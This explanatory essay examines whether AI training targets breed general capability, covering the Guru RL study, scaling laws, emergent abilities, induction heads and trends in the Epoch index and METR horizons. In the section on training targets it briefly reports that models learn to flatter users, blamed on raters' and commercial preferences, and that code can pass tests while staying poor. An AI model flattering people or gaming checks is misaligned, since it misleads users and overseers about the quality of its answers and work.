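In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) varied the breadth of the training target. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The simulation problems involve working out what a program will output, or what input it received. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters either on 3,000 problems from one domain or on a mixture of 18,000, with 3,000 from each domain.

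The model often improved at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on problems from other domains, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when it practised them directly. Training on all six domains together did as well as specialised training in each domain, and sometimes better. This suggests a model can learn six domains at once with little interference. However, the mixed run had six times as many problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the narrow or the broad target is better for a given amount of compute.

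The researchers narrowed the target further by keeping mainly the harder mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics competition after the same number of training steps, but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test.

Cheng and colleagues then trained both sizes of model on the whole Guru collection, using 160 processors for about three days per model. Over 17 tests, the smaller model averaged 43.3 per cent, 7.9 points more than the best comparable model, and the larger one averaged 54.2 per cent, a lead of 6.7 points. Some leads on individual tests were much larger. On one type of logic puzzle, the smaller model scored 39.4 per cent, while comparable models trained mostly on mathematics and science scored at most 1 per cent. But Guru included puzzles of that type, and 15 of the 17 tests came from its six domains, so a model trained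 on all six would naturally average higher than one trained on fewer.

The two remaining tests are a fairer measure of transfer. One checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the other mixes many kinds of task. The smaller Guru model did slightly worse on both than General Reasoner, a rival trained on a narrower range of subjects. The larger Guru model roughly tied with its best rival on the first test and led by 5.5 points on the second. Breadth also had a drawback, since a rival that specialised in mathematics beat the larger Guru model by 47.5 to 34.9 per cent on the competition problems. Rewarding a model for success in six domains clearly produces ability in those domains, but there is little evidence that it produces ability in others.

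### What pretraining hides

All of these language models had learned from a very wide range of text before the narrow training began. If reinforcement learning on mathematics then improves a model's performance on other tasks, we can't infer that a model trained only on mathematics would develop those abilities.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that mathematics, programming and science benefited from unrelated training because they are common in pretraining text, so the model already had the relevant knowledge and many kinds of practice could bring it out. They cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics. Such rewards contain no information about how to do mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

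Giving a model many attempts at a problem is another way to look for hidden ability. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model did better than the original model when each had a few attempts, but the original caught up when each had 64. Training had mostly made the model more likely to find, in fewer attempts, solutions that the original could already produce. On the logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, the trained model found correct answers that the original did not reach even with many attempts. That looks more like a new skill, and it was one the model had practised directly.

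Earlier pretraining can make a narrow target look more general than it is, because training on that target brings out abilities the model had already learned from broad data. It can also make a narrow target look worse than it is, because a model that is already good at many things has little to gain from transfer and a lot to lose from specialising in one subject. Subtracting the model's starting score doesn't correct for this, since the question is what the same training would have done to a system without that pretraining.

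Training from scratch avoids the problem. MuZero was trained from scratch but only on narrow targets, and AdA only on broad ones. Seth and colleagues varied the breadth of the target properly, but in small worlds where an agent can do little besides move objects. None of these experiments compares the general ability of two large networks of equal size, one trained from scratch on a narrow target and the other on a broad one.

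### An experiment that would separate the targets

The missing experiment would start with identical untrained networks and give each the same compute. One group would learn only to predict computer code, with the English comments removed. A second would learn from a mixture of code, prose, mathematics, music, chess games, protein sequences and any other available data. A third would learn from code for the first half of training and the mixture for the second. The third group is needed because Christiano's argument is about what happens when the target changes.

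The researchers would set aside whole families of tasks rather than just individual examples, since AdA's failure with the tool shows how different the two can be. Tests in English would be unfair to a network that has seen only code, so the researchers could instead take copies of each network at, say, 50 points during training, let each copy practise every held-out task on the same small number of examples, and then record its score. This would measure whether a system can *learn* unfamiliar tasks, which is half of what generality means. They should report average scores as well as the number of tasks passed, because a pass mark can make a gradual rise look sudden.

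If both groups get equal compute and the broad group trains on 100 subjects, each subject gets only a hundredth of the training. *FEAST* describes the same competition in reinforcement learning, where more attempts at one kind of problem leave fewer for the rest. The broad group might therefore start slowly, in which case a short experiment would wrongly favour the narrow one. AdA's results suggest that the researchers should not just mix the subjects at random. Any compute used to choose the material automatically should count towards the total.

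The experiment would take a manageable amount of computation. Training a network with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or some 4,000 hours on one modern processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second. Three groups with three runs each would take about 37,000 processor-hours, a little over three times what Cheng and colleagues used to train one of their full models. At the scale of GPT-3, the same design would take about two million processor-hours.

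As in the ideal selection experiment described earlier, a jump that came only after the switch would support Christiano's view, and a jump in the broad group would support Yudkowsky's, especially if it came at about the same amount of compute in all three runs. If the networks trained only on code kept pace with the broad group throughout, the choice of target would matter much less than either of them supposes.

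## How abilities grow with scale under a fixed training method

Researchers have rarely varied the breadth of a large model's training target on its own. They have much more evidence about what happens when the target and method stay fixed while the network, the dataset or the compute grows. In 2021 Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether scaling curves would look distinctive when a model reached a core of generality, and this evidence comes closest to answering that question.

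### The smooth fall in loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, and it approaches zero as p approaches 1. Pretraining lowers the average loss over billions of tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Whenever a single quantity limited performance, the loss followed a power law:

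L = (X₀/X)^α

Here X is the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the compute, and X₀ is a constant. The exponent α was about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5 per cent, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending at the upper end.

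Kaplan's team also tested the models on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher than the loss on text like the training data by a roughly constant amount, and both fell together as the models grew. The models did not suddenly become much better at less familiar writing at any size. But books and web pages have a lot in common, and the largest of these models had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

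### What later work revised

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite training data. If N grows while D stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β, and lowering it further requires more data.

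Kaplan's team recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow equally. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, although Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, had used about the same compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out the compute used by the last layer and raising the learning rate in an unsuitable way at the start of training.

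Hoffmann's team made a mistake too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the software fitting the formula had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

It implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio that Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla.

The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. To match Chinchilla with only 300 billion tokens, developers would have needed a model with roughly 2.2 trillion parameters and about seven times Chinchilla's compute. These figures are rough because the fitted constants are uncertain. For about two years, then, the field overlooked a simple change that was as effective as a severalfold increase in compute. This supports Ngo's doubt that researchers continually pursue every simple but powerful change, although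 the change barely lowered the loss.

How large a gain looks also depends on what the vertical axis measures. By the same formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, which is less than 3 per cent of the total loss but about a third of the loss above the floor.

More recent work has adjusted the formula again. Hoffmann's version adds the effects of size and data, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together helps more than the sum of the separate gains. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. In their own experiments, this cut the average error in predicting the loss of three much larger models from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent, but on another team's data the corresponding error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found evidence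 that size and data interact. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute, and worse as the gap widened. These findings are good reasons to distrust long extrapolations, but none of the revised curves contains a sudden break.

### Sudden rises on individual tasks

On particular tasks, however, small models can score no better than chance while larger ones score much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

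GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues expected better data or training methods to lower it.

Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training target might be the cause. But PaLM, a later model with a similar architecture, did better than chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training.

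Some techniques also helped only once models reached a certain size. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Anyone who tried this technique only on small models would have thought it useless, which bears on Ngo's worry about ideas that change how much a system gains from compute.

### All-or-nothing scoring

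*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
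|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, the model gets much better at each token but still fails nearly every question. Between the second and last rows, accuracy per token rises by about a quarter, while accuracy on whole answers rises eightfold. Christiano's rule that the target can move smoothly while other measures jump holds here, even though nothing changes suddenly inside the model. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer's team rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct and found that performance improved gradually as models got larger.

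All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a jump in ability, but it can't produce one from slow progress. To go from 11 to 90 per cent of whole answers correct, a model must reduce its loss per answer token by a factor of about 22. If that loss halved with each tenfold increase in compute, this improvement would take four or five such increases. So when a model goes from failing a task to succeeding at it within a single tenfold increase, its performance on each token must also have improved quickly.

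Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They accepted that scoring by exact match could hide gradual gains, and found that on six emergent tasks the loss was already falling while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only chooses an option and partial credit does not apply.

A replacement score can also measure something less useful. Token edit distance, for example, counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to a word-unscrambling task, where it improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and correlated poorly with whether the answer was exactly right. People often need the whole answer to be right, since a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the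 wrong person. A gradual improvement per token can therefore still cause a steep rise in usefulness.

### Induction heads

Some abrupt changes do happen inside the network. A Transformer's attention heads each control which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a type called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a passage contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so it works with tokens that never appeared together in training.

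In-context learning means using earlier material in a passage to predict later material, without any change to the parameters. Olsson's team measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. They analysed 34 Transformers, and in those with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short stretch early in training, when induction heads also formed. When the team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the ability rose at that point instead. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational.

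The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first labels each token with the token before it, and the second uses those labels to find where to copy from. Neither head is much use alone, which probably helps to explain the sudden rise, as in the neglected-component model.

A sudden rise in ability can still be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified Transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make the wait about four times as long.

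Induction heads are a modest example of what Yudkowsky's core is supposed to be. They are a compact mechanism that training never targeted, they appear abruptly, and they are useful for text on any subject. The training loss shows a small bump when they form. But they form early in training in models of every size beyond one layer, so the bump doesn't appear on a plot of *final* loss against model size.

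### How much depends on luck

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting parameters and can also determine the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks with different seeds at each size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

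The proportion of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose 20 per cent succeed at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the one after. A developer who trains one network at each size may see two failures followed by a success and conclude that the third size crossed a threshold, even though the success rate rose steadily. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once.

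Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold, but at a much smaller size than the apparent one. No one-layer network learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was, but some three-layer networks did. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) similarly describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring rule.

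The split between success and failure remained when Zhao's team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so it was not a result of all-or-nothing scoring. They also took pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, replaced the final layers with random values 80 times, and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Loss on the questions again formed separate groups, while the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a typical training loss was not enough to tell whether a network had learned to answer the questions.

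The proportion of questions in the training mixture had much the same effect as model size. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, almost every version failed when questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture. At 10 per cent the versions split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all did at least about as well as chance. The model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded reliably at 10 per cent. Giving a skill more weight in the target therefore made growth start sooner, in a smaller model, but didn't make it smoother, because individual runs still tended to have the skill or lack it. The skill was very basic, though, since the failing versions mostly hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

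Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the same kind of variation during the training of Pythia language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly. The timing varied between seeds, but was earlier on average in larger models. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task.

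The researchers then took a model from just before an ability appeared and gave 16 of its attention heads the patterns they would develop shortly afterwards. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network had been almost ready. In a separate artificial task, the loss fell in sudden steps after long plateaus. When the researchers biased the network towards the correct attention pattern from the beginning, it learned smoothly and almost at once, but like Shah's monkey breeder, they had to know in advance what to encourage.

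### Forecasting an ability before training

Forecasting individual abilities is harder than forecasting loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scaling laws for task performance have proved much noisier and less reliable. It therefore focuses on the best performance models can attain rather than the average trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate from the results of existing models. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, and it also worked on families of models it hadn't seen. However, it needs the early part of a model's accuracy curve, so developers can use it to predict how a training run is likely to continue, but not to forecast an ability before the run starts. A low average error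 could also hide a large error on a task that suddenly improves.

Another method is to train small models directly on the ability in question. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that this can make an ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. Developers can use this method to look for a skill they suspect larger models will acquire, but they have to think of the skill first, and Yudkowsky's concern is about tasks that hardly anyone is watching.

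### Whether the loss would reveal a core of generality

The studies of loss found no sharp break as models grew. This is some evidence against a core that arrives suddenly and helps to predict most kinds of text, because the arrival of induction heads, which help with many kinds of text, was noticeable. But the studies fitted their curves to models with at most tens of billions of parameters, so they can't rule out a break in larger models.

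A smooth curve also reveals little about what a model has learned. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points. The loss followed power laws, as it does for language, although the models only had to learn which points are connected. They also describe a theory in which a model learns many separate tasks, and the average loss follows a power law if the frequencies of the tasks do. A smooth curve could therefore be the sum of many small jumps.

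An important ability can have almost no effect on a model's average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a kind of reasoning the model lacks, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0004, or about 0.02 per cent of a loss of 2. That drop would go unnoticed, because Videau's improved formula typically misses by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent even within the range of models used to fit it.

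A core of deep generality might well have little effect on a model's average loss, because most text is predictable from grammar, common knowledge and what came earlier in the passage. Very little of it records somebody solving a new kind of problem. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting such a core if they measured the loss separately on those rare passages, using several training seeds at each model size.

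## What frontier developers optimise, and how fast capability has grown

Developers minimise pretraining loss only in the first stage of training. They then train the model on other targets, and customers judge it by what it can do rather than by how well it predicts text. To decide whether AI development optimises directly for generality, we have to look at all these targets and at how test scores have grown under them.

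### Four targets

Developers of the leading models have added these targets roughly in the order shown.

| Target | What earns a better score | What developers hope to get |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | A high probability for the next token | Broad knowledge and command of language |
| Human preference | An answer that raters or users like better | Helpful and accurate answers |
| Checkable answers | A result that passes an automatic check | Good reasoning |
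| Long tasks with tools | A finished piece of work that passes its tests | Useful work without supervision |

All four are proxies. A model can predict a false sentence as easily as a true one if people write the false one often, and raters can prefer an answer because it flatters them. A program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain. Long tasks with tools, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase, are closest to the work customers pay for, but developers still need some way to score the result.

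The later targets are closer to useful work but cover fewer subjects, because automatic checks exist mainly in mathematics and programming, while ordinary text covers everything. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in hsu.cy (2025), says that tasks are easier to automate when they are easier to verify, and that ability at other tasks has to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation. Developers may badly want a model that gives good legal advice, but much of its legal ability will be by-product generality. Ngo's worry about proxies therefore applies to most of the work that people do.

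Developers also select at a higher level, by trying many training methods and keeping those whose models do well on a range of tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Selecting methods this way is close to selecting for generality directly. But the training itself doesn't use such an index. It mostly optimises narrower things, because each change to the parameters depends on the text or problems the model is given.

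### Karpathy's contrast with animals

In the essay *The space of minds* (late 2025), Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world, and it spends much of its brainpower on allies and rivals. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Developers then fine-tune it to collect rewards on sets of problems, and increasingly select the versions that keep users coming back. Karpathy thinks this commercial pressure explains why models flatter people. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), he called the models ghosts or spirits rather than animals, because they come from imitating what humans have put on the internet.

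Karpathy thinks animals are under more pressure to be general than language models are, which is nearly the reverse of what Christiano's argument assumes. He reasons that animals face many tasks at once and can die if they fail at any of them, while there is no such penalty when a language model miscounts the letter r in "strawberry".

Training on an average allows gaps in ability that natural selection would remove if survival required success at every task. Suppose one system succeeds 80 per cent of the time at each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds at eight and always fails at two. Both average 80 per cent, but if survival requires success at all ten, the first system survives about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰) and the second never does.

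Karpathy is right that animals face stronger pressure to be evenly capable, but natural selection removes only the gaps that matter to the animal. An ape can die from misjudging a branch or a rival, but not from being unable to do algebra. Selection therefore favoured even performance across a fairly short list of tasks, while AI developers train on an enormous list and accept failures on it. Christiano can still be right that developers aim at far more of the tasks by which we measure the human jump in capability.

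### Uneven ability

Recent results show the gaps Karpathy would expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of this spread may come from differences in difficulty, since watching a run for faults could be easier for people too.

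Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a similar contrast in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. Over six months, however, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. A newer model may also be worse at some things. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, although this is one user's impression.

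Uneven ability could cause a jump. A system can replace a person completely only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may be far above human level. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe in all circumstances. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly when such cars became common. But it objects that the same thing should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare, and that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them.

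### Putting general capability on one scale

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one number. A combined scale is necessary because a single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100 per cent, so it can't distinguish among the models in either group.

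The formula that Epoch used for a similar index of mathematics shows the principle. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73 per cent, two units to 88 and four to 98. The last two units add only ten percentage points, so a steady rise in ability looks like a slowdown on a test that models have nearly mastered.

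A single number can summarise a model's capabilities well only if scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* expresses confidence that the index tracks a single underlying factor of progress, but says that the factor is hard to interpret. It resembles the general factor that researchers found across primate species, and the same caution applies, because measures can rise together without one causing another. For example, age would explain most of the variation in height, vocabulary and running speed among children of different ages.

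Newer AI models tend to have more compute, more data and better training in every subject that developers care about. Those advantages would produce a general factor even without anything like Yudkowsky's core of generality. Comparing models of the same date and compute, as psychologists compare people of the same age, would be a better test for such a core. A single score also hides uneven ability, because two models with opposite strengths can get the same score.

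### The index since 2023

The first six scores below come from data that Epoch AI accessed in September 2026. The last two come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and use a revised method. The revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
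| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 were the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Epoch fitted one straight line to the leading reasoning models and another to the leading non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other by 6.

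In an earlier analysis of data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch looked for the date when growth changed speed. The best fit was April 2024, when the rate rose by nearly 90 per cent, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When Epoch resampled the data, the estimated date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, and the estimated increase ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Epoch's method may explain why growth appears to speed up months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch required the two lines it fitted to meet. If capability actually jumped in September and then grew faster, connected lines can fit that pattern only by bending earlier. Epoch later fitted two separate lines, and the steeper one, extended backwards, crosses the other in about February 2024. The early date is therefore compatible with a jump in September, and isn't evidence that some unknown improvement came first.

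### How large the jump was

AI Impacts' formula for the size of a discontinuity needs the earlier rate of progress. The index rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3.0 points a year. It then rose by 5.8 points in less than three months, when o1-preview came out. The size of the discontinuity is

5.8 ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 1.7 years

An earlier edition of Epoch's data gives 1.4 years, so one and a half years is a fair summary. The uncertainty is larger than the difference between editions, because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-preview, from 132.2 to 139.3, would by itself put the jump anywhere between half a year and nearly three years.

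How far ahead o1-preview was also depends on the trend it is compared with. Progress was slow in the 15 months before June 2024. A line through all the leading non-reasoning models, including some released after o1-preview, is about twice as steep as the trend for those months, and o1-preview was only about half a year ahead of it. A stricter test would treat the whole move to reasoning models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, as one advance. That advance was 12.7 points in six months, or about 3.7 years ahead of the slow trend.

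None of these figures comes close to ten years, the size above which AI Impacts considers jumps rare. To count as a moderate discontinuity against the slow trend, o1-preview would have had to score about 161, a level that no model reached until April 2026. At the present rate of 14 points a year, a single release would have to gain more than 140 points to qualify. Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 120 points more than StableLM 7B, a small model from April 2023 that scored 54. AI Impacts said in advance that a substantial discontinuity on a measure people had already been trying to improve would make it expect more discontinuities in AI, but the index contains none.

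Changes at the top of the index have become smaller and more frequent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 gained five points on GPT-6 Astra in a little over two months. By AI Impacts' formula, that is about two months ahead of the current trend. Measured from the trend line, it was about five months ahead, at the upper edge of the range in which Epoch expected 90 per cent of new leaders to fall. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but caution that it is one data point.

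### A change of target in 2024

The clearest step in the index came when developers changed what they were training for. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had been a small part of training, and it became a much larger part with the reasoning models. Christiano described roughly this kind of shift in apes, although he expected the field of AI as a whole to avoid it. Developers had always aimed at usefulness, but they found a better proxy for it partway through. The resulting jump was small by AI Impacts' standard.

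We can't attribute all of the faster growth to the new target, because several other things changed within the same few months, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Developers relied more on reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and to use much more compute while answering. The report tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. Several curves that bend smoothly upwards did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether there was a jump.

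On the fourth measure, a benchmark called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign that progress was speeding up. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately tried to improve. We would expect this difference if progress is fastest on the tasks developers target and transfers only partly to others, as in the experiments on reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of speed.

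If the pattern holds, optimising for checkable answers has raised measured capability more than it has raised general ability. Someone who tracked only mathematics and programming would conclude that AI was improving two or three times faster than before, but WeirdML results show no such acceleration.

### Time horizons and unfamiliar puzzles

The release of o1-preview in September 2024 was a jump on one measure, but it was on trend on METR's time horizon. In the older METR results that Epoch reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes. That is roughly the gain expected over three months at the rate of growth since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about five minutes. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October.

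Epoch estimates that growth in the horizon sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024. The horizon reached 39 minutes with o1, 91 with o3 in April 2025, 137 with GPT-5 and 289 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A new method that makes little difference at first and then improves quickly would produce this pattern.

The most recent horizons are hard to measure. According to Globaia, METR's series runs from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, which is about 15 doublings, or one every five or six months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, partly because it has few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval around the older estimate ran from under two hours to about 20 hours.

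The tasks are also mostly software engineering, chosen because success is clear and agents can check their own work, so they are similar to what developers train for. METR publishes a horizon for 80 per cent success too, which is always much shorter. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evidence on public models and warned that such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

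ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring the second half of the definition of generality, because its designers built it around unfamiliar tasks. On version 2, the best score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 95.0 per cent in September 2026, although OpenAI reported the second figure itself. On version 3, where the foundation's standard software connected the models to the puzzles, the best score rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in the six months to September 2026.

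These rises are very fast, but percentages exaggerate how sudden they were, because steady gains in ability can produce a sharp jump in score. In Epoch's formula with a = 1, going from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent takes 5.8 units of ability. A model that started at 0.5 per cent and gained one unit every month would still score below 4 per cent after two months, then reach about 21 per cent after four and 43 per cent after five.

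AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of the rise on version 3, because a new test that starts near zero has no earlier trend to compare it with. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the puzzles still are, because developers can train on similar ones once the format is public. The test then gradually comes to measure performance on practised tasks instead of adaptation to new ones. The scores show that models can now do many tasks they couldn't do a year earlier, but are weaker evidence that a model would cope with a new *kind* of task when it first meets one.

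### Growing effort behind the curves

None of these curves measures the return on a fixed amount of effort. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Developers also learned to use compute better, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

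Hardware growth probably doesn't explain why the index sped up. A sixfold rise is about 2.6 doublings, so six index points a year is about 2.3 points per doubling. A 2.5-fold rise is about 1.3 doublings, so 14 points a year is nearly 11 per doubling. The comparison is crude because new capacity is used to serve customers as well as to train models, and chips that arrived in 2023 may have produced their main results a year or two later. But the index rose faster while additions of hardware grew more slowly, which suggests that developers were getting more out of their compute.

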